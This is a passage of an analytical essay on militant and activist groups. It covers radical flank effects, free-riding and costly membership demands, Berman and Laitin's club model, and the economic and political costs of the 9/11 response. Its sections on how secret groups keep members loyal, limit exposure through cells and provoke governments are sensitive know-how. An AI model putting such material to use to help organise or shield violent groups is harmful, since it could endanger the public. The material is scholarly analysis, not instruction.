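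Later attempts at Exxon went badly too. Follow This, a Dutch group of activist shareholders, asked the company to set tougher climate targets and won 28 percent of the vote in 2022 but only 11 percent in 2023. When Follow This tried again with an American investment firm in 2024, Exxon sued them both and they withdrew the proposal. CalPERS, California's large public pension fund, voted against all of Exxon's directors in response, but they all kept their seats, with 95 percent support on average. By then Exxon was making large profits, so other shareholders had less to complain about.

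Animal rights activists failed in a similar way at Oxford University, which was building a new laboratory. The contractor pulled out under pressure in 2004, and work stopped for more than a year. The university then hired contractors whose names it kept secret, obtained a court order restricting protests, and opened the laboratory in 2008. Activists can't put pressure on a supplier they can't identify, so secrecy protected the university much as a Bank of England account protected Huntingdon.

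As with abandoned terrorist plots, most campaigns that come to nothing leave no record, so these examples don't give a failure rate.

### The radical flank effect

Illegal protest might also help or hurt a cause indirectly, by changing how people see its more moderate supporters. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. It is positive if moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if the extremists discredit the whole movement.

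Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments for *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), one about animal rights and one about the climate, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants all read the same description of a moderate group, alongside a description of another group in the same movement that had radical aims, radical tactics or neither. They supported the moderate group more when the other group used tactics such as destroying property, but radical aims alone made no such difference. The radical tactics seem to have made the moderates look less extreme, so participants identified with them more. The effects were modest, and reading about an imaginary group for a few minutes is very different from being stuck in traffic because of a real one.

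In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a November 2022 protest by the British group Just Stop Oil, whose members disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. The researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent, a net gain of about 37 people in the sample. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

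That result fits the experiments, but the survey had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard the news. Something else that month could have raised support, and people who were growing more interested in the climate may have noticed both organisations more. The protest didn't measurably change support for climate policies, but prosecutors estimated that it cost the economy about £765,000 and the police more than £1.1 million. Five organisers received prison sentences of four or five years.

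A larger German study, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl's *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience in Germany* (2024), found a similarly small effect on concern about climate change. It compared 24,535 survey answers from just before and just after climate protests. Concern was 1.2 percentage points higher afterwards, on average, and the study found no group whose concern clearly fell. This is reassuring for activists who worry about putting people off, but concern about the climate is not the same as support for moderate campaigners.

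Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it would stop its protests because its demand for an end to new oil and gas licences had become government policy. The Labour Party arguably had many other reasons to adopt that policy, and none of these studies can show that the protests caused it.

Violence may have the opposite effect. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow estimated how Black-led protests in the 1960s affected American elections. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic vote in nearby counties by about 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Protests in which protesters turned violent moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, which he thinks was probably enough to decide the 1968 presidential election. Those protests involved far more people than any of the campaigns against Huntingdon, Elbit or Exxon, so a raid by eight people would presumably move far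 fewer votes.

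## Whether devotion solves the problems of acting together

Someone who joins a raid on an arms factory risks years in prison for a result that every supporter of the cause enjoys, including those who stayed at home. Economists call it free-riding when people enjoy the results of a shared effort but leave the work and risk to others. If devoted people don't free-ride, a committed group may achieve much more than an ordinary group of the same size. But a secret group can also fail because a single member talks to the police, and devotion may be less help against that.

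### Free-riding and group size

The economist Mancur Olson made the problem famous in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). His encyclopedia entry *Collective action* (2008) gives the example of farmers who want a tariff on imported crops. A tariff would raise crop prices for every farmer, including those who never paid dues to the organisation that lobbied for it, and one farmer's dues almost never decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps the money, even when all farmers would be better off if everyone paid.

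The problem gets worse as the group grows. Suppose $100 of effort by one member brings the group $500 in benefits, which everyone shares equally. In a group of four, that member gets $125 back, so even a selfish person would make the effort. In a group of ten they get $50 back, and in a group of a million they get a twentieth of a cent. Members of a small group can also see who isn't helping and bargain with them. Olson thought large groups need "selective incentives", meaning rewards or punishments that depend on whether a person contributed. Some unions, for example, have made membership a condition of employment. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

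Even a cell of four can have a free-rider problem, because Olson's group includes everyone who would benefit, not just the people who act. If four people fight to free a nation of ten million from foreign rule, each gets about one ten-millionth of the benefit, so a purely selfish person would never join them.

The sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell think Olson's argument holds only when the cost of a benefit rises with the number of people who share it. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it. In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), they suppose that one person in a hundred is willing and able to pay for such a benefit alone. A group of ten then has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, a group of a hundred has a 63 percent chance, and a group of a thousand almost certainly includes one.

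They also show that a larger population may need fewer contributors. If software costs $125 and every user will give $5, 25 people must contribute to buy it. If users would give $5 on average but a few would give much more, 15 contributors are enough among 100 users and, by their figures, seven are enough among 10,000.

This applies quite well to attacks on institutions. Burning down a factory takes the same effort whether a hundred people or a million hate its owner, so a large movement is more likely than a small one to contain the few people who would do it. But Oliver and Marwell take people's willingness as given and don't explain how a group finds willing people or keeps the others out.

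### Costly demands

Strict churches have the same difficulty, because they want members who will help and not just enjoy the company. In *Sacrifice and Stigma* (1992), the economist Laurence Iannaccone argues that strange, unpleasant rules about food, clothes or leisure help some religious groups thrive by driving away people who want the benefits without doing the work. These benefits are club goods, meaning that the group can deny them to outsiders.

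A useless demand can leave a group's members better off, as a small example shows. Suppose ten people run a mutual-aid group. A member who does a full share of the work creates $10,000 of benefits a year, split equally among the ten, at a personal cost of $4,000. If everyone works, each gains $6,000. But a member who shirks saves $4,000 and loses only $1,000 in benefits. If five committed members work anyway and five half-hearted members don't, everyone receives $5,000 in benefits, so the half-hearted gain $5,000 each and the committed only $1,000.

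Now the group requires three months of unpaid religious study every year. The committed members are labourers, who lose $3,000 in wages, and the half-hearted are engineers, who lose $12,000. An engineer who joined nine committed members would receive $9,000 in benefits and end up $3,000 worse off, so the engineers stay away. Ten committed members then gain $6,000 each from the work and lose $3,000 to the study. Each nets $3,000, which is $2,000 more than before, although the study produced nothing.

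The demand for study works only because it costs the half-hearted more than the committed. It must cost the half-hearted over $9,000 to keep them out, but the committed less than $5,000 to be worth their while. If it cost everyone the same, no amount of study could do both. The engineers stay away because of their wages, not their beliefs, so what looks like devotion may partly be a lack of other options.

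Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the idea on 120 students who had no shared faith or cause. Each student got ten tokens to keep or give to their group of four. A token normally paid its owner 1 unit if kept, or all four members 0.4 units each if given away. Students could also ask to join a group in which kept tokens paid less, as little as 0.55 units, and the difference was lost.

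Among students who had already played a normal round, members of these sacrifice groups gave away an average of 3.75 of their ten tokens, far short of full cooperation but more than the 1.34 given in the other groups. Students whose other answers marked them as free-riders chose sacrifice groups only about 16 percent of the time, while the rest did so between 42 and 59 percent of the time. So the demand for sacrifice kept out many free-riders, though some got in. Members probably also gave more partly because keeping tokens had become less rewarding.

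### Why defection matters more to armed groups

One disloyal member can destroy an armed group, whereas a lazy member of a church only leaves some work undone. Berman and Laitin (2008), in *Religion, Terrorism and Public Goods*, illustrate this with a convoy on a road with many checkpoints, each with a guard who could rob it. The convoy arrives only if every guard stays honest. They think its members' loyalty explains how the Taliban secured trade routes in the 1990s that far more experienced Afghan warlords couldn't. Taliban recruits had spent years in religious seminaries that taught few marketable skills, which was a sacrifice and also left them with less to gain by leaving.

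In simplified form, a member stays loyal as long as

$$C + d > B + w$$

where $C$ is the value of the group's services to the member, $d$ is the value they place on doing their duty, $B$ is what someone would pay them to defect, and $w$ is what they could earn elsewhere. Suppose the group's school and clinic are worth $30,000 to a member's family, duty is worth $10,000 and outside work would pay $15,000. The member stays loyal unless someone offers more than $25,000. If the group adds a widow's pension worth another $30,000, it takes more than $55,000.

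Governments will presumably pay more to stop a bigger attack. Groups that provide services should therefore be able to trust their members with more ambitious plans, and should kill more people per attack. Berman and Laitin tested this on groups in Israel, the Palestinian territories and Lebanon:

| Group | Provides services | Deaths per international attack, 1968–2006 | Deaths per suicide attack, 1981–2003 |
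|---|---|---|---|
| Hamas | Yes | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Hezbollah | Yes | 5.0 | 17.3 |
| Palestinian Islamic Jihad | No | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| All groups with services | Yes | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| All groups without services | No | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Islamic Jihad is the most useful comparison because it shares Hamas's theology but has no network of services. It was about half as lethal as Hamas. Size alone doesn't explain the gap, since the secular movement Fatah was large but also less lethal than Hamas.

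But only two groups in the data provide services, so anything else they had in common could explain the difference. Hezbollah's average for suicide attacks also depends heavily on a few events. If the data include the two Beirut bombings of October 1983, as seems likely, those account for about 300 of the roughly 760 deaths from its suicide attacks. Without them, the combined average for Hamas and Hezbollah falls from 11.4 to about 8.7, still well above 3.3.

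Training is a plausible rival explanation. *Applications of the Club Model to the Economics of Terrorism* (Ray, 2019) describes how Israel deported members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad to Lebanon, where they spent a year alongside Hezbollah. After they returned in 1993, casualties per attack by the two groups rose from about two to around ten. Islamic Jihad offered no services, so the club model can't easily explain why its attacks became deadlier too.

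Some of the model's other assumptions are also uncertain. Services are club goods only if the group withholds them from the disloyal, and Berman and Laitin admit that this is hard to document for Hamas and Hezbollah. They also expected groups with services to choose suicide attacks more often, yet such attacks made up 35 percent of the total for both Hamas and Islamic Jihad. *Doing Good While Killing* (2022), which uses data on many armed groups, finds that they provide services mainly to undermine the state's authority. That doesn't rule out the club model, since a clinic opened for that purpose could still make the group's members reluctant to leave.

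Ray tested the model more broadly with data on terrorist attacks between 2007 and 2013. Measures of how easily groups could extract commitment were significantly linked to both terrorism in general and suicide attacks. But the measures describe whole countries, so they can't show whether the groups with the harshest demands were the deadliest.

### Devoted actors

The club model treats members of armed groups as people who weigh gains against losses. The anthropologist Scott Atran thinks some of the most dangerous members don't. His "devoted actors" hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or comfort, and feel at one with a group that shares them. The psychologist William Swann calls this feeling identity fusion. Researchers often measure it by asking people to choose from pictures of a small circle, which represents them, and a larger one, which represents the group. The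 pictures range from fully separate circles to the small circle inside the large one, and people who choose the last picture count as fused.

Swann, the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and two colleagues used this measure in *Brothers in Arms* (2014), a survey of 179 Libyans who had joined battalions fighting Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Nearly everyone was fused with both their family and their battalion. When asked which group they felt closest to, nearly half of the frontline fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with just over a quarter of those who had provided support such as transport.

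The survey doesn't show that fusion made people fight. Men who already felt closest to their comrades may have volunteered for the front, or the fighting may have brought them closer. The survey also couldn't include fighters who had died or gone home.

*The Devoted Actor's Will to Fight and the Spiritual Dimension of Human Conflict* (2017), by Atran, Ángel Gómez and colleagues, draws on interviews in northern Iraq with men who had fought against the Islamic State, and on follow-up online studies of thousands of people in Spain. Those most willing to fight and die were fused with a group and held values they considered sacred, and some put those values ahead of their own families. They also thought a side's spiritual strength mattered more than its weapons. The researchers checked the fighters' answers against their behaviour in battle, which makes the results more credible than a survey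 of students alone.

An earlier study by Atran, Gómez and Hammad Sheikh surveyed 260 Moroccan civilians in two neighbourhoods that had produced militants. People were most willing to make sacrifices for Islamic law if they both held it sacred and were fused with a close group of friends. This suggests that belief and friendship reinforce each other, which doesn't fit well with the view in *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* that people join mainly for company and that the politics is secondary.

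All these studies measure willingness, which may not be what armed groups lack. Berman and Laitin argue that suicide attackers are fairly easy to recruit, and that planners and helpers who won't defect are harder to find. Someone who sees their comrades as family is presumably less likely to inform on them, but none of the studies measured that. The studies also don't show that fused fighters are better at planning, choosing targets or building bombs.

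### Fanaticism

In an essay, David Althaus and co-authors describe a more extreme form of devotion, ideological fanaticism. They define it by absolute certainty, a division of people into good and evil, and readiness to use any means, including brutal violence. They distinguish it from strong moral conviction. Martin Luther King Jr. held views that were radical for his time, but he stayed open to evidence, worked with people outside his own group and opposed violence.

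Althaus and co-authors think fanatics are more likely to attempt violent seizures of power and better at carrying them out. A common purpose and intense loyalty can help them coordinate against opponents who are divided and self-interested. Fanatics also use terror and propaganda that others would refuse to use, and their threats are easier to believe. Lenin and Mao both came to power through violence at the head of such movements.

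Althaus and co-authors estimate that fanatical actors were responsible for 69 percent of deaths from mass violence since 1800, or about 174 million. Many of the classifications are debatable, as they acknowledge. Totalitarian regimes caused almost 80 percent of those 174 million deaths, and they accept that, historically, small groups couldn't cause much harm unless they controlled a state. The death toll is therefore mostly evidence of what fanatics do once they have an army and a police force.

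The essay also concedes that fanaticism has serious handicaps, starting with poor judgement. The Islamic State spent resources defending Dabiq, a Syrian town of little military value, because of a prophecy that a final battle would take place there. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best physicists, and its nuclear programme suffered partly because some Nazis rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". Some fanatical regimes have limited this damage by letting engineers and generals think freely about weapons. A group of twelve would find this harder than a state would, because it can't set up a separate department for people who doubt the doctrine.

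Fanatics also have trouble building coalitions. They see moderates as weak or corrupt and other kinds of fanatics as mortal enemies. There are exceptions, such as the pact between Hitler and Stalin, which lasted almost two years. But a small group that needs to win over many more people is unlikely to succeed if it despises them.

Ray's data on 255 terrorist groups from 1970 to 2014 point the other way, at least for alliances between armed groups. Religious groups gained more from allies than secular groups did. His model predicts that a religious group with five allies kills 56 percent more people per attack than one with none. Secular groups gained a little from their first few allies but lost from having more than five. Not all religious groups are fanatical, though, and groups that are already deadly may attract more allies.

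### The arithmetic of betrayal

However devoted its members are, a secret group becomes easier to expose as it grows. Suppose each member has a 0.05 chance of exposing the whole group in a given year, by informing on it, confessing after an arrest or making a careless phone call. If these chances are independent, a group of $n$ people stays hidden for the year with probability

$$(1 - 0.05)^n$$

That is 0.81 for four people, 0.38 for nineteen and less than 0.01 for a hundred. Over three years, the chances fall to 0.54 for four people and 0.05 for nineteen. Nobody knows the true rate, which surely varies a lot between groups, so it's worth seeing how much depends on it:

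| Chance that a member exposes the group in a year | 4 members | 19 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 66% | 14% | Almost zero |
| 0.05 | 81% | 38% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 83% | 37% |
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 98% | 90% |

Devotion has its largest effect on secrecy. If costly demands and loyalty cut the rate at which each member exposes the group from 0.05 to 0.01, the group can be about five times as large and stay hidden equally well. So devotion may matter more for letting twenty people work together in secret than for making four people braver.

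But devotion mainly reduces deliberate betrayal. Suppose 0.03 of the original 0.05 comes from informing and 0.02 from mistakes. Members who would never inform still make mistakes, so nineteen of them stay hidden with probability 0.68. If their zeal also makes them reckless and doubles the rate of mistakes, the probability drops to 0.46, not much better than the original 0.38. Outsiders can also pretend to be devoted. Demands such as a year of study or prayer should put off some police informants, but an agency can pay its people to meet them.

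Members' chances of exposure aren't independent, either. Members and the friends they recruit may come to police attention together, and one captured laptop can expose everyone. The number of possible contacts also grows faster than the number of members. Four people form six pairs, nineteen form 171 and a hundred form 4,950. If exposure comes mostly from messages between members, large groups are in even more danger than the table suggests.

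### Control and secrecy

In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), the political scientist Jacob Shapiro argues that leaders of secret groups have to choose between controlling their members and staying hidden. Members often have different aims from those of their leaders. Some steal money, and others want to kill more people than the leaders think useful. Leaders can require reports, receipts and permission for each attack, but these create evidence and contacts that the police can follow. If leaders require none of these, members may waste money and carry out attacks that turn supporters against the group.

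The resulting bureaucracy can look absurd. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, criticised operatives in Yemen for buying a new fax machine when a cheaper used one would have worked. According to *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, members of Italy's Red Brigades spent more time on paperwork than on training or attacks. If closer supervision also raised each member's yearly chance of exposing the group from 5 to 8 percent, the chance of a nineteen-person group staying hidden for a year would fall from 38 to 21 percent, by the arithmetic above.

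Devotion should help, because someone who wants exactly what the leader wants doesn't need watching. But devoted people may still disagree with their leaders about how to serve the cause. In 2005 Zawahiri wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, who led al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, warning that filmed beheadings and attacks on Shia civilians were reducing public support for the movement. Zarqawi's group kept attacking Shia civilians. Zarqawi was committed to the cause, but Zawahiri was far away and had few ways to make him obey.

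A group can reduce the damage from each betrayal by dividing into cells that know little about one another. If a hundred people form 25 separate cells of four and the rate is 0.05, about 20 of the cells should survive the year, whereas a single group of a hundred would almost certainly be exposed. But dividing into cells doesn't protect a plan that depends on many people. If an attack needs five cells to work together, the probability that all five stay hidden is 0.36, the same as for a single group of twenty.

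Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Calvert Jones think this structure has further drawbacks. Their article *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008) argues that scattered networks are less flexible and easier to beat than is commonly believed. Cells that rarely communicate can't easily share what they learn, so they repeat one another's mistakes. Nobody has the authority to settle disputes or cancel a bad plan. Recruiting through friends and relatives keeps out informers, but it also limits the skills a group can find. And people who hear only from one another tend to take foolish risks.

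Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones's main example is al-Qaeda. Before the September 11 attacks it had training camps, specialised committees and a fairly clear hierarchy in Afghanistan, where the Taliban protected it. After the American invasion it became more of a loose network. Many analysts saw this as a new danger, but Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones thought the change had weakened it. If they are right, the nineteen hijackers depended on an organisation that could operate fairly openly, and nineteen equally devoted people without such an organisation would probably have achieved much less.

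Simple attacks need less coordination. Palestine Action's activists could learn from its published manual without meeting the people who wrote it. That works for throwing paint or smashing windows, where a failed attempt does little harm to the wider campaign. It would work less well for an attack that required years of training and several teams acting on the same day.

### Splits and purges

About a fifth of the terrorist groups in RAND's data had splintered by 2006. Devotion may make splintering more likely. People who believe they are defending a sacred principle find it hard to compromise over tactics, and members who compete to prove their loyalty can push one another towards more extreme positions. Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State both wanted a caliphate governed by Islamic law, but al-Qaeda's leaders disowned the Islamic State in 2014, and the two groups' fighters were soon killing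 each other in Syria.

Demands for sacrifice can also escalate until they harm the group itself. In the winter of 1971–72, the United Red Army, a Japanese revolutionary group, gathered about 29 members at mountain hideouts to train. The leaders required them to criticise their own lack of commitment and had the others beat those who fell short. Twelve members, about two fifths of the group, died from beatings, exposure to the cold or execution before the police caught the leaders in February 1972.

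Fear of informers can have the same result. In the mid-1980s, communist rebels on the Philippine island of Mindanao tortured and killed hundreds of their own members as suspected government spies, most of them probably innocent. A purge like this can also increase the risk of informing, because staying becomes more dangerous than leaving, which gives loyal members a reason to go to the police.

A split doesn't always make a movement less dangerous. In 1969 the IRA divided over whether to take seats in parliaments it regarded as illegitimate and how to respond to violence in Northern Ireland. The more militant side became the Provisional IRA, which killed more people than any other group in the conflict and bombed the Brighton hotel in 1984.

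## How much of the harm comes from the institution's own response

A small group controls only its own attack, however well its members work together. The institution's response can do far more harm than the attack, and the American response to September 11, 2001, is a clear example.

### What the attacks cost

The 9/11 Commission estimated that the plotters spent between $400,000 and $500,000 over nearly two years. *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* (Mueller and Stewart, 2014) values the lives lost at $20 billion and the physical damage at $30 billion. That is $50 billion of direct harm, or $100,000 for each dollar the plotters spent if they spent $500,000.

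Mueller and Stewart put the full loss from the September 11 attacks at about $200 billion, including lost output and smaller items, though they call this figure somewhat high. Much of the lost output was induced harm, because people stopped flying and travelling. The University of Southern California reported that interrupted business cost the country $109 billion, while output in the New York area fell by only $14 billion. Some people drove instead of flying, and Mueller and Stewart's earlier article *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011) cites an estimate that fear of flying and slower airports had caused 2,300 extra road deaths by the end of 2003, compared with the 2,977 people the hijackers killed.

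*The True Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars* (2026), an overview from Brown University's Costs of War Project, reports that the United States had spent or committed more than $8 trillion on the wars and related programmes by 2021. That is $16 million for each dollar the plotters spent, and 160 times the direct harm.

| What the count includes | Loss | Loss per dollar of a $500,000 plot | Loss per dollar of al-Qaeda's budget for two years ($60 million) |
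|---|---|---|---|
| Lives and property | $50 billion | 100,000 | 830 |
| The same, with lost output | $200 billion | 400,000 | 3,300 |
| Government spending afterwards, without Iraq and Syria (rough) | $4.5 trillion | 9 million | 75,000 |
| All government spending afterwards | $8 trillion | 16 million | 130,000 |

(The dollars come from different years, but adjusting them wouldn't change the picture.)

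The table includes the last column because the commission's estimate covers only the plot. The *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, a companion study, explains that the estimate leaves out the camps where al-Qaeda selected and trained the hijackers. The CIA thought al-Qaeda needed about $30 million a year, of which $10 million to $20 million went to the Taliban in return for a safe haven. Counting two years of this spending toward one plot overstates its cost, since al-Qaeda had other projects. A fair ratio probably lies between the two columns, and even the lower one, 830 to 1, is outsized harm.

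The wars also killed far more people than the attacks did. The Costs of War Project estimates that war violence had killed between 905,000 and 940,000 people by 2023, including at least 408,000 civilians. Most of the dead were not American, so any count of American losses leaves out most of this harm.

### Whether Iraq belongs in the count

By a rough estimate, $3.5 trillion of Brown's $8 trillion total depends on treating the Iraq war as a consequence of the attacks. A 25th-anniversary tally in City Journal, the magazine of a free-market think tank, puts the Pentagon's direct costs at $1.2 trillion for Afghanistan and the same for Iraq and Syria together. Brown's total also includes about $1 trillion for homeland security, along with interest, future care for veterans and increases in the ordinary defence budget. If the remaining $7 trillion divides evenly between the two wars, as the direct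 costs do, Iraq and Syria account for $3.5 trillion.

One objection to blaming the Iraq war on the September 11 attacks is that governments chose to invade. Kydd and Walter's *The Strategies of Terrorism* (2006) notes that the Bush administration's wish to overthrow Saddam Hussein predated the attacks. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that any foreign government had funded the plot. France and Germany refused to take part in the invasion despite having seen the same attacks.

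But the decision to invade Iraq can still be a consequence of the attacks, because Congress and the public probably wouldn't have backed an invasion in 2003 without them. If there was a 20 percent chance of an invasion anyway and the attacks made it certain, they would account for 80 percent of the cost, or $2.8 trillion. Nobody knows the real probability, and if it was 70 percent, the attacks would account for only about $1 trillion.

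The objection applies to more than Iraq. Few people dispute that the attacks caused the invasion of Afghanistan, but nothing about them required American troops to stay for twenty years. If we left out all harm that resulted from a government's choices, almost no induced harm would remain. It seems better to count this harm as induced and to consider separately who deserves the blame.

### Attrition and provocation

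A weak group that makes threats may be bluffing. Kydd and Walter, both political scientists, see terrorist attacks as costly signals, meaning acts too expensive for a bluffer to copy. On their account, terrorists can't impose their will by force, so they try to change what others believe. They describe five strategies:

| Strategy | Whom the attackers want to persuade | What they want them to believe |
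|---|---|---|
| Attrition | The enemy government | The group can keep imposing heavy costs |
| Intimidation | The local population | The group can punish disobedience, and the government can't stop it |
| Provocation | The group's potential supporters | The government is so bad that they must fight it |
| Spoiling | The enemy government | Moderates on the group's side can't keep a peace deal |
| Outbidding | The group's potential supporters | The group is more determined than its rivals |

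Attrition works best when the target has little at stake, can't easily retaliate and tolerates losses poorly. The Beirut bombings fit this description, and the United States withdrew from Lebanon. Provocation works only if the government hits back. According to *Do the Means Match the Ends*, a study of terrorist tactics, attrition improves a group's bargaining position, while provocation brings it recruits, shelter and foreign sponsors so that it can later take what it wants by force.

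Kydd and Walter think the September 11 attacks were probably meant both to provoke the United States and to make it withdraw. Their evidence for provocation includes a 2004 video in which Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, boasted of how easy it had been to provoke the Bush administration. But by then the wars had gone badly for the United States, which gave him good reason to claim credit for them. In 1996 he had mocked the Americans for leaving Beirut and Somalia after losing soldiers there, which suggests that he expected them to withdraw again. The American invasion also deprived al-Qaeda of its bases in Afghanistan. If bin Laden wanted an invasion, it was odd to attack before his Taliban hosts had beaten the Northern Alliance, the Afghan rivals who then helped the United States overthrow them.

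Whatever he intended, the response also helped a strategy of attrition. In the same video he said that al-Qaeda was bleeding America towards bankruptcy. Kydd and Walter warn that attrition becomes more likely to succeed as the United States spends more on counterterrorism of doubtful use, because that spending adds to its losses. But America didn't go bankrupt. The whole $8 trillion is about a quarter of what the country now produces in a year. In *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks*, Rose and Blomberg (2010) tried to explain why the attacks fell so far short of ruining the economy, with particular attention to the economy's resilience.

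### How provocation works

Groups that want to overthrow a government usually hate it far more than the people they claim to represent do. Provocation is meant to close that gap:

1. The group attacks, then hides among people who mostly don't support it.
2. The government wants to hit back but can't reliably tell militants from bystanders.
3. It strikes widely and harms many bystanders.
4. Some of those people, and others who saw what happened, decide that the group was right about the government and join or help it.

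The effect of a crackdown depends heavily on the government's information. Suppose a district has 10,000 people, 50 of them militants. The security forces correctly suspect 90 percent of the militants but wrongly suspect 2 percent of everyone else. If they raid every suspect's home, they catch 45 militants and raid 199 innocent people, so about four raids in five hit the wrong target. If a quarter of those 199 people join the group in anger, it gains 50 members and ends up with 55, more than it started with. If the forces wrongly suspected only 0.2 percent of bystanders, they would raid about 20 innocent people. Even if all 20 joined the group, it would shrink to 25.

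Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Eric Dickson, whose model Kydd and Walter describe, argue that a government's response can change people's minds by showing them what the government is like, not only by making them angry. If it could have struck carefully but didn't, bystanders can conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them, and moderates have less reason to think they could negotiate with it. In Spain, repressive measures in the Basque region turned many Basques against the government even when they didn't approve of attacks by the separatist group ETA.

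Provocation works only against a government capable of what Kydd and Walter call "middling levels of brutality". A government that won't punish people indiscriminately can't be provoked, and one willing to commit genocide would destroy the people the group hopes to recruit.

Leaders may understand all this and still order a large operation. It might kill the group's leaders or deter other groups, which could outweigh the anger it causes. Leaders also have to satisfy voters, who want to see something done. Infiltrating cells, sharing intelligence and making quiet arrests harm fewer bystanders, but voters can't see most of this work. An elected leader may therefore choose air strikes even when good police work would prevent more attacks. The pressure to act visibly may be weaker for leaders whom voters already consider tough.

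### Tests of provocation

Attacks seem to push voters towards parties that promise a harder line. Claude Berrebi and Esteban Klor compared Israeli localities in *Are Voters Sensitive to Terrorism?* (2008) and found that a fatal attack in a locality within three months of an election raised the right-wing parties' share of the vote there by about 1.35 percentage points. That shift is small, but it could decide a close election.

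There is also evidence that attacks draw retaliation. In *The Cycle of Violence?* (2008), David Jaeger and Daniele Paserman analysed daily deaths in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict from 2000 to 2005. Palestinian deaths rose predictably after Palestinians killed Israelis, but the reverse didn't hold. Johannes Haushofer and colleagues later counted rocket fire as well as deaths, and found that both sides retaliated. Neither study establishes how large a proportionate response would have been.

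It is less clear whether the response helps the attackers. The strongest evidence that it does comes from Vietnam, where American planners gave each hamlet a security score, which a computer rounded before it was used to help choose bombing targets. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets with almost identical scores that were rounded in different directions. Those rounded down were more likely to be bombed, and bombing increased communist activity and weakened local government. Because the hamlets were otherwise so similar, it is unlikely that these differences arose simply because the air force bombed places that were already turning communist.

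Evidence from Chechnya suggests the opposite. Jason Lyall's *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009) matched villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it didn't. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. The shelling may have made villagers hate Russia more, but it didn't lead to more attacks nearby. Perhaps Russia was brutal enough to fall outside the middling range, though any contrary result could easily be explained away like that.

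The choice of victims may matter more than the amount of force. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism* (2015), Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor studied Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses. Suicide attacks fell after the army demolished attackers' homes, but rose after it demolished houses because of their location. This fits the theory that punishment deters better when people can avoid it. People could avoid the first kind of demolition by not becoming attackers, but could do little about the second.

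These studies all cover conflicts in which the government or an occupying army was already fighting among the population, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a few people attack a distant country. The evidence on al-Qaeda is mostly descriptive. Kydd and Walter cite a 2004 report that the invasion of Iraq greatly helped its recruitment and fundraising. By 2011, however, the central organisation had fewer than 150 people, according to a former intelligence officer cited by Mueller and Stewart. The backlash seems to have helped the wider movement, including the branch in Iraq that later became the Islamic State, more than it helped the group that carried out the attacks, which still failed to achieve its main aims.

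### Putting a price on security

Some of the response must have prevented further attacks, so the whole cost isn't waste. Mueller and Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer, propose a simple way to test whether security spending is worth it:

$$\text{benefit} = \text{probability of a successful attack} \times \text{loss} \times \text{reduction in risk}$$

Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives the number of attacks that would have to be on the way each year for the spending to break even. By 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the attacks. Mueller and Stewart assume that this extra money cut the risk by 45 percentage points, on top of the protection that older measures and public vigilance already gave. For attacks that each do $100 million of damage, the calculation in millions of dollars is

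$$\frac{75{,}000}{100 \times 0.45} \approx 1{,}667$$

or more than four attacks a day. For attacks as costly as September 11, the answer is about five every six years. Mueller and Stewart count 54 cases of Islamist plots or attacks inside the United States in the twelve years after 2001, which killed 19 people in total. Even if police had missed every plot, the damage would have been nowhere near enough.

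A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. The Cato Institute's *Countering Terrorism in the United States* (2017) calculates that, at $15 million per life saved, $72 billion of annual security spending would have to prevent about 4,800 deaths a year to be justified. Islamist terrorists had been killing about seven people a year. Some security spending may still be justified by this method. The FBI's counterterrorism budget was about $3 billion. If it cut the risk by 90 percent, it would pay for itself by stopping one attack on the scale of September 11 every sixty years, which seems quite plausible.

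The calculation is weakest for rare, extreme attacks. A nuclear bomb in Manhattan might cost $5 trillion, and the extra $75 billion a year would break even if such an attack would otherwise happen once in thirty years. The chance of getting through 25 years without one would be 43 percent if the yearly risk were one in thirty, and 92 percent if it were one in three hundred. So 25 years without a nuclear attack is weak evidence about which figure is closer, although only the higher risk would justify the spending. Mueller and Stewart think the risk is very small. They also say that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing that in particular. This is a good argument against spending on airport queues, but it doesn't help us estimate the probability.

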